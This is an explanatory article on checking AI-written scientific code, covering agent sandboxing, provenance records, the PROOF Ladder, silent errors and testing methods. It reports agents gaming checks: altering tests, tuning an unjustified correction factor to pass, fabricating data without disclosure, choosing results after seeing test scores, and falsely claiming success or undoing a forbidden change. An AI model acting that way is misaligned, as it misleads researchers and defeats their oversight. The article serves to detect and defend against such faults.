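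A tolerance is how far a number may lie from the expected value and still count as a match. Exact equality is often too strict, because computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the last decimal. But a tolerance that is too wide hides real errors. If one daily reading of 21.4 °C is recorded as 27.4 °C, the mean for a 30-day month rises by 0.2 °C. A tolerance of 0.05 °C would catch this error, but one of 0.5 °C would not. Researchers should set the tolerance before seeing any results, so that they are not tempted to choose one that the results happen to meet.

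Researchers should keep some known answers where the agent cannot read them. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that models often alter tests to make them pass, or insert invented data and dummy functions that satisfy a test without doing the work. A researcher who has worked out 20 monthly means by hand could give the agent ten to test against and keep the other ten on a different computer. If the finished code passes the first ten and fails the rest, it fits the examples but not the specification. Once the researcher tells the agent which case failed, the agent can patch that case alone, so the next round needs new hidden answers.

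None of this helps if the researcher does not know the right method. Auslander would therefore allow AI-written code in research only from people who could have devised the underlying solution themselves. Sutter met this demanding standard and still presented a faulty void finder. He knew how to handle survey edges but had no test for them.

### Protecting the raw data and confining the agent

An agent often has the same permissions as the person who started it, as King, Abowd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development*. If the researcher can delete the only copy of a field season's measurements, the agent probably can too. Barnes considers such accidental deletions rare with modern agents, but if the original data are lost, nothing can be checked against them later.

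Written instructions offer some protection. In *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, Barba (2026) recommends an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of every session. She cites an analysis by GitHub of more than 2,500 such files, which found that the most useful convention was to list what the agent should always do, what it should ask about first and what it must never do. Overwriting raw data belongs on the list of things it must never do.

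But an agent may fail to follow an instruction. King and colleagues call language models unreliable security gatekeepers and want the surrounding system to enforce the limits. For raw data, this means a read-only setting that the agent cannot reverse. An agent running under the researcher's own account may be able to undo an ordinary read-only flag, so the restriction has to come from outside the agent's environment. Cleaned data then goes into a new file.

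The usual way to confine an agent is a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. Software inside it can reach only the folders and network connections that the researcher opens. In vaibify, which uses Docker, a common container system, the researcher chooses among four network settings, from no connection to full access. The default allows public websites but blocks the local network. Web access affects checking as well as security, because an agent that can search the web may find published values that the researcher meant to hide from it.

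Building a vaibify container can take more than an hour, which is too long for a throwaway plot. But the harm an agent can do depends on what it can access, and a group can still lose its archive when an agent is only making an unimportant plot. A quicker alternative is to copy the few files the agent needs into a separate folder and run the agent under a user account that can't write anywhere else.

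Full isolation is not always practical. King and colleagues describe a six-person team that built an index of how well landscapes and communities withstand wildfire. The team's agents needed direct access to a shared high-performance computer, so they could not run in an isolated environment. The team instead limited the agents to the project's folders and denied them access to home directories, stored passwords and shared system files. This reduced the risk to other people's work but did not remove it.

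King and colleagues used only public data, but they also explain how they would handle confidential records. The agent would write the code using simulated data, and a person would then move the code to a place the agent can't see and run it on the real records. This approach would suit a statistical agency, as long as the simulated data contains the same oddities as the real data, such as missing-value codes and mixed units.

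### Keeping track of code and outputs

A container protects everything outside it, but the agent can still change any writable file inside. Version control shows what the agent changed. The researcher saves a snapshot of the project, called a commit, with a message explaining the change, and can later compare any two snapshots or go back to an earlier one. Bridgeford and colleagues advise committing working code before an agent makes a major change, so that if the session goes badly, the researcher loses only the time spent on it.

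A commit message matters most when somebody is looking for a fault much later. Barba contrasts "update solver" with a message that names the equation in which a sign was wrong and explains how the error went undetected in an earlier test. She estimates that the fuller message could save a successor two weeks of searching. Agents can draft such messages, but a person has to check that they describe what changed.

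Large data files are awkward to keep under version control, but a hash can show whether one has changed. SHA-256, the hash function that vaibify uses, mixes each 64-byte block of a file into a running 256-bit number. The final number is the file's hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Two different files could in theory share a hash, but nobody has found such a pair.

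A hash shows whether a file has changed, but not whether its contents are correct. A file of wrong temperatures keeps the same hash as long as nobody edits it, and rewriting 21.4 as 21.40 changes the hash even though the temperature is the same. The list of hashes also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it, because an agent that can edit both the data and the list can change the data and update the hashes to match.

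Even with all of this in place, a result can go out of date unnoticed. In an example from Barnes, a script in step 2 of a project creates a data file that step 8 uses. An agent later modifies the step 2 script without alerting the researcher, so the result of step 8 no longer matches the code that supposedly produced it.

The agent's change may even be an improvement. Suppose step 2 converts Fahrenheit to Celsius and step 8 calculates a warming trend. After the trend is in the draft paper, the agent corrects the conversion for three stations and reruns step 2. The project now contains correct code, correct data and a trend calculated from the uncorrected data. Each file may still pass its own tests, because the error comes from running step 8 before the correction.

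Dependency tracking records which steps use which files, so it can catch results that rely on outdated data. In vaibify, a file used by a later step must either have existed before that step began or match, byte for byte, the version the researcher last verified. By default, the program checks file times and hashes every five seconds. If an earlier step produces different data, the program marks the later steps that depend on those data as failed and alerts the researcher. The hashes prevent needless alarms when someone reruns a step and gets an identical file.

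To find these connections, vaibify scans code in any of 11 programming languages for commands that read files. It can miss indirect connections, which the researcher has to add by hand. Older workflow programs such as Snakemake also track dependencies. A group that uses neither can delete every derived file before release, rerun the whole project from the raw data and compare the new results with those in the paper. That would expose the old trend and would mostly use computer time.

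Someone still has to look at the records. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, tracking software can confirm that a run is repeatable with its recorded settings. It does not confirm that the agent described those same settings in its write-up, or make anyone compare the two. vaibify requires the researcher to approve each step, but it places no conditions on when or why they approve, and the record does not show whether they did so carefully or in a hurry.

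### Recording prompts, models and manual edits

Researchers disagree about how much of the conversation with an AI system to keep. Barnes wants to keep the full transcript, a record of the model used for each prompt, and a "supervision log" of every file change, including changes people make by hand. Later researchers could then search the prompts for a misconception that led to a wrong method. If a model turns out to have a systematic fault, the log would also help them find the code that model wrote.

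Barba considers a complete record of prompts both unmanageable and mistaken. A long session is mostly dead ends and rephrased requests, so she would instead keep the tests, the commit history and a file of decisions. Each entry in that file gives the circumstances, the choice, the alternatives and the consequences. In one of her examples, a project stores its matrices in a compressed format because the full versions would not fit in memory, and some plotting code will need changes as a result. Without the entry, a newcomer could not tell whether the format was deliberate.

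King and colleagues take a position in between, putting important decisions in the project's own files and saving a chat when it contains critical information that appears nowhere else. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) also calls for a record of why each change happened, with every action labelled by research phase so people can search the log.

Barba is right that hardly anyone will read a whole transcript, and a decision file is far more useful in daily work. But the file contains only the choices that somebody recognised as choices. If an agent dropped all stations with fewer than ten years of data and the researcher never noticed, the file will have no entry for it, though the transcript may show when and how it happened. Text takes up little space, so for a published result it makes sense to maintain the decision file and store the transcripts in case problems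 come up.

Transcripts can contain confidential or personal information, so the researcher has to review them before release. Recording also has to start on the first day. Barnes lost most of the early prompts he used to build vaibify, so he could not include a prompt log with the program. A transcript also does not let anyone recreate the code exactly. Barba notes that the same prompt may produce different code a month later.

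### The PROOF Ladder

Barnes combines many of these practices in a six-level scale, the PROOF Ladder. PROOF stands for provenance, reproducibility, openness, oversight and falsifiability. Provenance is the record of where data and code came from and who or what changed them.

| Level | What it requires | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-consistent | Version control, and passing tests that run most of the code (ideally 95% or more) | The project's files agree with each other and with its tests | Nobody outside can examine the work |
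| 2. Published | Public data and a full statement of how the researchers used AI | Outsiders can see the results and the declared role of AI | How to reproduce the results exactly |
| 3. Reproducible | Instructions, a recorded software environment, hashes, and the researchers' statement that they have rebuilt the results | The same code and inputs give the same results again | Where the inputs came from, if the raw data is absent, and how AI shaped the code |
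| 4. Traceable | Raw data, a public history of every file, prompt transcripts and a supervision log | Outsiders can follow a result back to the original observations | Whether a different AI agent would get the same result |
| 5. Regenerated | A new analysis with at least one different agent, brought up to level 4 | A second set of code gives results within the published tolerances | Whether independent researchers would agree |
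| 6. Attested | Public, verifiable statements from independent researchers who have also regenerated the results | Other people obtained results within the same tolerances | Whether the result is true |

A group has to decide at the outset which level it is aiming for, because the higher levels depend on earlier work. Level 4 needs transcripts from before the project reached level 1, and level 5 needs tolerances that the researchers published at level 2. Level 3 with stored transcripts is a reasonable aim for most published results. An official dataset needs level 4, because a user who questions a value has to be able to trace it back to its source.

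Barnes modelled the ladder mainly on SLSA, a scheme that helps companies confirm nobody has maliciously altered their software. The ladder likewise guards against unnoticed changes, but offers much less protection against code that was wrong from the start. Chang's program reversed the same sign every time he ran it, so his structures could in principle have reached level 4 with the error intact. Level 5 is the first to require a second set of code, which might have handled the sign correctly. But the new analysis follows the original publication, so it may repeat an error in the method.

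Barnes says that even at level 6, a result may not describe the universe correctly. The observations may be faulty, the researchers may have misunderstood the problem, or several AI agents may have introduced the same bug. As a demonstration, he used vaibify to estimate when waste heat from AI data centres would make the Earth uninhabitable, and took the project to level 3. Anyone can reproduce the answer, early 2031, byte for byte. But it assumes that Google handles 10% of the world's AI traffic and that growth continues at the same exponential rate. Leaving out the earliest data point moves the date to 2035. Barnes tells readers not to take the estimate as a forecast.

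The ladder is one researcher's proposal. Barnes calls the levels somewhat arbitrary and his ideas "proposals at best or assertions at worst". Nobody has shown that results at higher levels contain fewer errors, or that the benefit justifies the work. vaibify can confirm a project only up to level 3.

AI agents wrote all of vaibify's roughly 200,000 lines of code, and Barnes never opened a source file. He relies on more than 16,000 unit tests and about 3,000 tests that deliberately break the code to see whether the unit tests fail. He reports that the program mostly works. A group that uses vaibify to control AI-written code is therefore trusting AI-written code that its creator has not read, and should change a file on purpose in a small project to check that its warnings appear.

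### How the "ten simple rules" papers compare

Several papers each give researchers ten rules for working with AI. Bridgeford and colleagues released theirs as a preprint in 2025 for people whose software will be used more than once. King and colleagues, writing for environmental scientists, and Auslander, writing for computational biologists, published theirs in the peer-reviewed journal *PLOS Computational Biology*. *Ten simple rules for optimal and careful use of generative AI* (Helmy, Jin and colleagues, 2025), published earlier in the same journal, covers generative AI in science more broadly.

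These papers mostly give researchers rules for how to work, whereas the PROOF Ladder grades the evidence they can show others afterwards. A scientist could follow every rule and leave an outsider with nothing to inspect, or reach level 3 of the ladder with a complete set of hashes but a poor method. The rules also put more emphasis on whether the researcher understands the problem, which the ladder barely measures.

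The sharpest disagreement is over how closely researchers should read the code. Auslander wants them to verify every line of AI-written code and treat it like a contribution from an anonymous stranger. Bridgeford and colleagues also expect researchers to read and understand it. King and colleagues put more emphasis on checking outputs at several stages, with review by the researcher's colleagues and by a second AI model. Barnes designed vaibify for researchers who examine only plots and data files and rely on automatic tests to check the code.

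Auslander is also the strictest about data. Her first rule forbids using generative AI to create or modify primary data, and she wants all data processed with code that others can audit. Under that rule, a model could help write a program that fills gaps in a temperature record, but it could not supply the missing temperatures.

This advice rests mainly on experience. Bridgeford and colleagues drew on their own use of coding tools, and concede that most sessions have flaws even when people follow the rules. King and colleagues developed their advice in workshop discussions and illustrated it with the wildfire project. None of these papers compares error rates between groups that followed the rules and groups that did not. Until someone does, a group can gather some evidence of its own by recording which check caught each error and how long the check took. It can then use those figures in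 place of the guessed 5% and 60%.

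## How AI-written code gives wrong results without failing

A program usually stops with an error message only when the computer cannot carry out an instruction, for example because a file is missing. If an instruction runs but does not suit the data, the program finishes and gives a wrong result with no error message, which is called a silent error. Coding agents run their code and fix it until it finishes, which removes the visible errors but can leave the silent ones.

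### Six causes and what they look like in the output

| Cause | What the code does | What it looks like in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method for the data | Computes a different quantity from the one the researcher wanted | A believable number under the wrong name |
| Faulty join | Duplicates or drops rows when it merges two tables | A changed row count, and shifted totals and averages |
| Leakage | Lets information from the test data into the training of a model | Accuracy that the model will not reach on new data |
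| Mishandled boundary | Treats the edge of a region, list or period like the middle | Odd values at the edge, or missing first or last items |
| Hidden fallback | Replaces the result of a failed step with a default | The same value many times over, or data that looks too clean |
| Unjustified correction factor | Multiplies a result by a number chosen to make it match | Close agreement on the tested cases and errors elsewhere |

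Choosing the wrong method is often the hardest error to detect. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) gives examples from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union. A program can use the total population where it needs the labour force, or nominal GDP, which includes inflation, where it needs real GDP. It can also confuse percentage points with percentage change. If unemployment goes from 5% to 6%, it has risen by one percentage point, or by 20%. Both calculations are correct, so a reviewer has to check which one the question requires.

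A faulty join is easier to detect, provided someone counts the rows. Suppose a table has one row for each of 1,000 patients, and an agent merges it with a table of addresses. Forty patients have moved, so each has two address rows. An ordinary merge keeps every match, so the merged table has 1,040 rows and counts those 40 patients twice. If they spent an average of 20 days in hospital and the other 960 spent 5, the true mean is 5.6 days, but the merged table gives about 6.2. But the row count doesn't always reveal the error. If another 40 patients had no address and the merge dropped them, the merged table would have 1,000 rows, with 40 patients missing and 40 counted twice.

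*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to put two top-five rankings side by side. Its code did not specify which rows belonged together, so it paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. In another case, a merge ran without errors but lost a whole year of data.

Leakage affects work that trains a model on some of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) gives an example in which code rescales all the data using the mean and spread of the training and test sets combined, so the training data carries information about the test data. A faulty join can also cause leakage. If a program randomly puts 80% of the 1,040 patient rows in the training set and 20% in the test set, about 13 of the 40 duplicated patients will have a row in each, and the model will be tested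 on some of the patients it was trained on.

Errors occur at the boundaries of a dataset because general-purpose code has to handle the missing values beyond them in some way. One common way to compute a five-day moving average treats the days before the record begins as zeros. If the temperature was 20 °C every day, the average is 12 °C for the first day and 16 °C for the second, and the rest of the record looks correct. Sutter's void finder made errors at the edges of a galaxy survey. People make the same kind of mistake in spreadsheets. Samsonau cites the well-known error in Reinhart and Rogoff's study of government debt, where an averaging formula left out five countries.

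Hidden fallbacks often start as a sensible precaution. A program that downloads the height of each weather station might use 100 metres whenever a download fails, so that one bad connection does not stop a long job. If it does not record the substitution, the dataset will contain a suspicious number of stations at exactly 100 metres, and every calculation that depends on height will use the wrong value for them.

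In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures in users' reports about AI coding tools, mostly from ordinary software work. They found that agents often suppressed errors or claimed success without evidence when they could not complete a task. One agent told a developer that it had undone a forbidden change to a settings file, but the change was still there. The reports come from users who noticed a problem, so they don't show how often these failures occur and probably miss many silent errors.

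A program can also give wrong results without failing when a language model runs as one of its steps. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) draws on 22 incidents in a working agent system. In four of them, material such as error logs or outdated alerts got into the model's input, and the model turned it into confident, false statements, including announcements of software releases that did not exist. The paper calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

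### A correction factor that passed the tests

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) contains the best-documented example of an unjustified correction factor. Nguyen, a cosmologist at the University of Tokyo, supervised Claude Code for 12 working days and 57 sessions while it built CLAX-PT, a module of about 2,100 lines that predicts how strongly galaxies cluster at different scales. The module produces nine curves called power spectra, and the agent could compare each one with the output of CLASS-PT, an established program for the same calculation.

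Nguyen documented 15 issues and reports that the agent resolved ten of them alone. In one of these, it had stored a matrix by rows where the reference program stored it by columns. In another, it had spaced the points of a grid evenly instead of logarithmically. Each time, a test failed by a clear amount, and the agent compared intermediate values with the reference until it found the wrong step. Two more issues took less time because Nguyen noticed that a result had the wrong overall size, which comparisons of the curves' shapes had not shown. The remaining three needed his judgment.

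The count of ten is slightly too high. The paper's appendix marks 11 of the 15 events as the agent's own work, but one of these changed how a test measured error, and another introduced the faulty correction factor. That leaves nine bugs that the agent fixed without help.

The biggest problem was visible from the start. Sound waves in the early universe left a ripple in how galaxies cluster, and later movements of matter smeared it. The agent's code applied the same smearing in every direction, but the real amount depends on the angle to the line of sight. This is because astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on the galaxy's own motion towards or away from us, so the map of galaxies is distorted along that line.

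Six of the nine spectra were therefore wrong by 8% to 86%. The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, and each adjustment that improved one spectrum made another worse. It kept its design when Nguyen asked it in general terms to reconsider, and changed course only when he named the missing physics. It then rebuilt that part of the code in a single session, and errors fell to 1–2%. The fault took a long time to fix, but the failing tests kept the wrong spectra from being accepted as a finished result.

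The tests did not catch the next fault. Two spectra still differed from the reference by 1–2%, and the tests required a difference of less than 1%. The agent multiplied one term of the formula by a number, α, and tried values between 0 and 1. At α = 0.27, all nine spectra came within 1% of the reference. Every test passed, and the agent saved this version.

But the agent had chosen 0.27 because it made the numbers agree for one set of assumptions about the universe. The number appears nowhere in CLASS-PT, and nobody had derived it from the theory. A constant chosen this way can pass one test and still give wrong results for other inputs. For example, suppose a program should square a number but multiplies it by 3 instead. If the only test uses the number 3, the program passes because it returns 9. Given the number 5, it returns 15 instead of 25.

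Nguyen noticed the problem by asking whether α corresponded to anything in the theory or had been copied from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that neither was true. Setting α to zero pushed some errors back above 1%, which showed that it was compensating for a fault elsewhere. The fault was that one part of the calculation still used the same smearing in every direction. Changing three lines corrected it, and all nine spectra then passed with no tuned number. The wrong version had lasted 50 minutes.

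Nguyen's written rules for the project had prohibited "fudge factors" from the beginning. The agent did not report α as a violation because it treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula. Nguyen writes that the project's tests at other cosmological parameters did not expose the correction. He argues that α would have given wrong predictions for any other cosmology, though he does not say by how much.

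This is one project with one supervisor, who wrote the account himself. The development log does not record who proposed each fix, so Nguyen relied partly on his memory and on the agent's own review of the logs. He also intervened only when the agent was stuck, so we can't tell from the record how often his advice would have been wrong. The account is useful for its detail, which shows that a scientist who had looked only at the test results would reasonably have accepted α.

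### How often AI analyses are silently wrong

Necula's benchmark comes closest to measuring this problem for official statistics. She gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same 30 questions about Eurostat data three times under each of four conditions. She counted an answer as correct only if the program ran and got the dataset, filters, values, unit and form of the result right. The filters select the part of a dataset that answers the question, such as women aged 15 to 24.

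| What the model had | Programs that ran, out of 90 | Correct answers, out of 90 | Silently wrong, as a share of programs that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question, the dataset's name and the output format | 71 | 25 | 65% |
| The same, plus a description of the dataset and its codes | 69 | 46 | 33% |
| The description, plus up to two retries with error messages | 90 | 69 | 23% |
| The description, plus up to two retries without error messages | 87 | 69 | 21% |

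The description of the dataset did the most to prevent silent errors. Without it, the model had to guess Eurostat's codes, and wrong filters caused 39 of its 46 silent errors. With the description, wrong filters caused only four silent errors.

Retries raised the number of correct answers because they gave crashed programs another attempt, and error messages did not raise it further. A retry began only after a visible failure, so a program that ran but gave a wrong number was never retried. An agent's report that it has fixed every error is therefore weak evidence that its code gives correct results.

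The 21% includes more than wrong numbers. Of the 18 silent errors behind it, 13 involved the unit or form of the result, such as a list where the question called for a single value. A careful user might notice some of these. Necula also disabled the model's extended reasoning, so the model might do better in normal use.

Scoring rules can distort such results too. In the first version of the experiment, Necula did not tell the model exactly how to label rankings and units, so the scoring program marked many good answers as wrong. This lowered the score for retries with error messages by 23.4 percentage points.

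Yan and colleagues audited DS-STAR, an agent system that repeatedly checks its own plans, on a more varied set of 1,054 tasks from three data-analysis benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 tasks, and on 405 of those it delivered a wrong result that looked normal. Those 405 are 38% of all the tasks, and the true share may be higher because the audit did not cover errors in answers that earned partial credit.

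The researchers then built RADAR, a system that checks an agent's operations against what it has recorded about the data. For example, if the full list of values in a column is "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States". With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RADAR reduced silent errors to 289.

The improvement was uneven. Errors in transforming data, such as faulty joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered results, while errors in choosing the data or its scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that a merge lacks a matching column, but recognizing that an analysis should have covered another group of patients requires understanding the question.

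Larger scientific tasks are harder still. The Apodex Team (2026), in *FrontierChallenge*, tested 12 models on 97 workflows in fields such as quantum chemistry, materials and life science. Each task required a complete set of results, which could include code, tables, figures and a report. The best scores in these studies were:

| Benchmark | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Necula's Eurostat questions | 76.7% exactly correct | Claude Sonnet 5, the only model tested |
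| KramaBench, 104 analyses of mixed files | 0.723 out of 1, or 0.747 when the agent received the right files | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RADAR |
| DABStep, hard questions about financial data | 47.1% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RADAR |
| *FrontierChallenge* | 20.6% of tasks fully completed | GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex, and Grok 4.6 with Claude Code |

A single missing item failed the whole task, so the 20.6% does not mean that the other results were silently wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol earned an average of 87.9 points out of 100. In electrochemistry and environmental work, the highest average was 94.9, yet no model completed any task. An almost complete result may be useful to a scientist who knows which part is missing. But in 75.5% of the failed runs with Claude Code, the agent claimed at the end that it had finished. Apodex also develops models, which completed at most 12.4% of the tasks, so the company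 had little to gain from making the benchmark look hard.

### Faults that a finished paper does not show

Some AI systems carry out the whole research process, from the idea to the written paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, data leakage, misusing measures of success, and selecting results after seeing them. They invented a task in which a program had to classify rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the task could not have been in the models' training data.

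Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both chose benchmarks badly. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it had access to earlier researchers' best scores, and 18% when it did not. The order in which the instructions listed measures of success affected which ones the systems reported, though neither system appeared to misuse the measures deliberately.

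To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. Without leakage, a method should then score at most about 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs, though it had not looked at the test data. In these runs and a few others, it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, once to save time, and neither paper disclosed it.

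Luo and colleagues tested selection with five versions of an experiment, ranked from best to worst on their training and validation results. Validation data is the data researchers use to choose between versions before the final test. They then swapped the test scores so that the worst version appeared to do best. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that version before the swap, but chose it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. When a system picks the highest test score from several attempts, part of that score is luck, so the published figure will be too high.

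Readers of a paper that reports only the chosen attempt cannot see the others. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect each of the four faults in sets of projects where half had the fault. Given only the paper, the model was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Luo and colleagues had planted some of the faults themselves, and they did not test human reviewers. The systems also ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to current ones. But the risk is the same for any system that has access to the test scores while choosing what to report.

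Newer agents can do the technical work well and still fail as researchers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and powerful processors. It read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a paper. It solved nearly all the technical problems by itself, and in one project it found a statistical error that had briefly made its main result appear reversed.

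One author from each original paper then graded the agent's version. They gave scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both versions. The agents had abandoned promising ideas after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the lack of an effect as a finding. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. In a case like this, the code may run exactly as intended even though the conclusion does not follow from the results.

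AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way. But they knew the subject well enough to see that the experiments could not support the conclusions, which a reader without that knowledge might have missed.

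### How this compares with code written by people

Chang's reversed sign was one of many silent errors in code written by people. Samsonau cites Kapoor and Narayanan, who documented data leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. He also cites experiments by Hatton in which the results of separate programs for the same algorithms agreed to six significant figures at first but to only one by the end.

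Samsonau's tool, scicode-lint, uses a language model to search scientific code for 66 known faults. He ran it on code from published papers that apply machine learning to science. In 24 of the 32 papers with suitable files, it found at least one fault that a second, stronger model classified as real. Many of the faults affect only speed or whether someone can repeat the run exactly, so a paper with a fault did not necessarily have wrong results. Of the 21 findings that the tool rated critical, a category that includes leakage, the second model classified only five as real.

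Direct comparisons of AI-written and human-written code come mainly from general software. Samsonau cites an analysis by CodeRabbit, a company that sells code-review tools, which found 1.7 times as many major issues in AI-assisted code as in human-written code. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* cites a 2025 study by Tambon and colleagues in which 35% of the code from language models was less robust than human-written code. More than 90% of the weaknesses came from missing conditional checks, such as a test for an empty table before computing an average. Without such a check, an analysis can produce a wrong result instead of stopping with an error.

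These studies do not show whether an AI agent makes more silent errors than a scientist doing the same analysis. Necula, Luo and colleagues, and the Apodex Team tested only AI systems. Yan and colleagues included human experts' results on KramaBench for reference but audited only AI systems for silent errors. Kirgis and colleagues had people and agents work on the same questions, but nobody graded the people's papers in the same way as the agents' or searched the people's code for faults.

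## Testing AI-written scientific code

A test compares a program's output with the correct output. In research, the correct output may be unknown because researchers wrote the program to find it. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A run without an error message is little evidence that the output is correct, as Necula's test on Eurostat data showed.

A researcher can run the program on a small problem with a known answer, or check its output against rules that any correct answer must satisfy. The quickest tests should come first, so that no one spends a day on simulations for a program with a basic fault, such as losing a tenth of its records.

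### Row counts, ranges and units

The first checks take minutes and need no theory. The number of records that went into each step should equal the number that came out plus the number the program rejected. After a merge, the researcher should also count the distinct identifiers, because dropped and duplicated rows can cancel out in the total.

The next step is to check the lowest, highest and most common values in each column. A minimum of -999 means the cleaning left in a missing-value code. A single value that appears too often may be a fallback that the code inserts without reporting it.

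A range check catches only impossible values, so it works better on small groups of records. A July reading of 86 can't be in Celsius, but a January reading of 30 °F (about -1 °C) looks like a hot day if mistaken for Celsius, and stands out only next to January readings from nearby stations. Researchers can build these checks into the program so that it stops when one fails, which also protects later runs on new data.

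### Known answers and limiting cases

Suppose an agent writes a program that computes the Earth's mean temperature from a grid in which every cell spans the same number of degrees. The cells do not cover equal areas, because circles of latitude shrink towards the poles. At latitude φ the circle has a circumference of 2πR cos φ, where R is the Earth's radius, so the area of a narrow band is proportional to cos φ. The program therefore has to weight each temperature T by the cosine of its latitude:

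mean = sum of (cos φ × T) ÷ sum of cos φ

A program that averages temperature over a latitude-longitude grid should weight each cell by the cosine of its latitude. For a cell at the equator at 30 °C and a cell at latitude 60° at 0 °C, the weights are 1 and 0.5, so the mean is (1 × 30 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 1.5 = 20 °C. If the AI agent leaves out the weights, the program returns 15 °C, which also looks plausible, and produces no error message. A known-answer test that runs the program on these two cells and requires 20 °C will catch the omission.

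A uniform temperature field is an obvious first test, but it cannot show that the weights themselves are wrong. If the temperature is 10 °C everywhere, the mean has to be 10, and both the correct program and the unweighted one return it, because weights make no difference when all the values are equal. The test can reveal other errors. A program that divides by the number of cells instead of the sum of the weights returns 7.5. If the cell at latitude 60 has no reading, a program that skips the reading but still counts its weight returns about 6.7.

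Limiting cases are extreme inputs for which the theory becomes simple. At the pole the cosine is zero, so a cell there should have no effect on the mean. The mean must also lie between the lowest and highest temperatures. Checking this range catches a common error with angles. Cosine functions in most programming languages expect radians, and a program that passes 60 degrees as 60 radians gets a weight of about -0.95. It then returns 630 °C for the two cells above, although it still returns 10 for the uniform field.

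Conservation laws provide similar checks. Suppose a program combines two rainfall cells, one with 10 mm over 100 square kilometres and the other with 4 mm over 50. The combined cell should have 8 mm, which keeps the total at 1.2 million cubic metres of water. A simple average gives 7 mm and loses an eighth of the water. The test needs only the totals before and after, so it works on real data too. However, a program that kept all the water but put it in the wrong places would still pass.

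Known answers can also come from earlier research. Running Chang's program on data from a protein with a well-established structure would probably have exposed the reversed sign before the first paper.

### Tests that work when nobody knows the answer

A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as theory requires. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either run. If every temperature rises by 5 degrees, so should the mean, and if the records are reordered, the mean should stay the same. A program that fails to weight grid cells by area passes both tests, because neither depends on latitude. A better test swaps the temperatures at the equator with those at latitude 60. The warmer temperatures then get less weight, so the mean has to fall. With one cell at 30 degrees on the equator and another at 0 degrees at latitude 60, the weighted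 mean falls from 20 to 10, while the unweighted mean stays at 15.

Shuffling the labels at random can reveal some kinds of data leakage. It leaves a model nothing to learn, so accuracy on new data should fall to the level of guessing. If accuracy stays well above that level, information about the test labels has probably leaked into training. This can happen when a program uses all the data, including the test set, to choose variables. Shuffling won't expose a program that rescales the training and test data together, because rescaling doesn't use the labels.

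A more demanding test is to plant a known signal in simulated data and see whether the program recovers it. For a climate analysis, a researcher could simulate 300 stations with a warming trend of 0.20 °C per decade, then add realistic noise, gaps, missing-value codes and a few stations in Fahrenheit. A single run can't reveal a small bias. If the estimates typically vary by 0.05 from one simulation to the next, one result of 0.19 is consistent with a correct program. But the average of 200 runs should lie within about 0.007 of the true value, so an average of 0.19 would mean that the program is biased. The researcher should also simulate stations with no trend, for which a 5% significance test should report a trend in about 5% of the runs.

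This test runs the whole program, including the steps that handle gaps and edges. A simulated galaxy survey with voids placed against its boundary would have tested the part of Sutter's method that failed. However, an agent may write both the simulation and the analysis, and make the same mistake in each. If the simulation wrongly treats all grid cells as equal in area, an unweighted mean will recover the planted value perfectly.

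If an established program does the same calculation, the researcher can compare its results with those of the AI-written code. For area-weighted means, climate scientists could use the Climate Data Operators, a standard set of tools. The comparison needs several different inputs, because Nguyen's agent matched its reference program at one set of cosmological parameters by tuning a correction factor. When two programs disagree, either one may be wrong, or both may be right under different definitions. For example, in a grid with cells centred on the poles, the cosine rule gives those cells no weight, while a program that computes exact areas gives them a small weight. A group without an established program can write a second program, which takes more work.

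### Breaking the code to test the tests

Tests can pass because the code is right or because they are too weak to detect its errors. A mutation test distinguishes the two cases by breaking the code on purpose. Each broken version is called a mutant, and the tests have "killed" it if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Barnes prefers the term "falsification test" because each deliberate break tests the claim that the unit tests would catch an error.

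The table shows three mutants of the temperature program and what four tests make of them.

| Test | Weight replaced with 1 | Degrees passed as radians | Division by the number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
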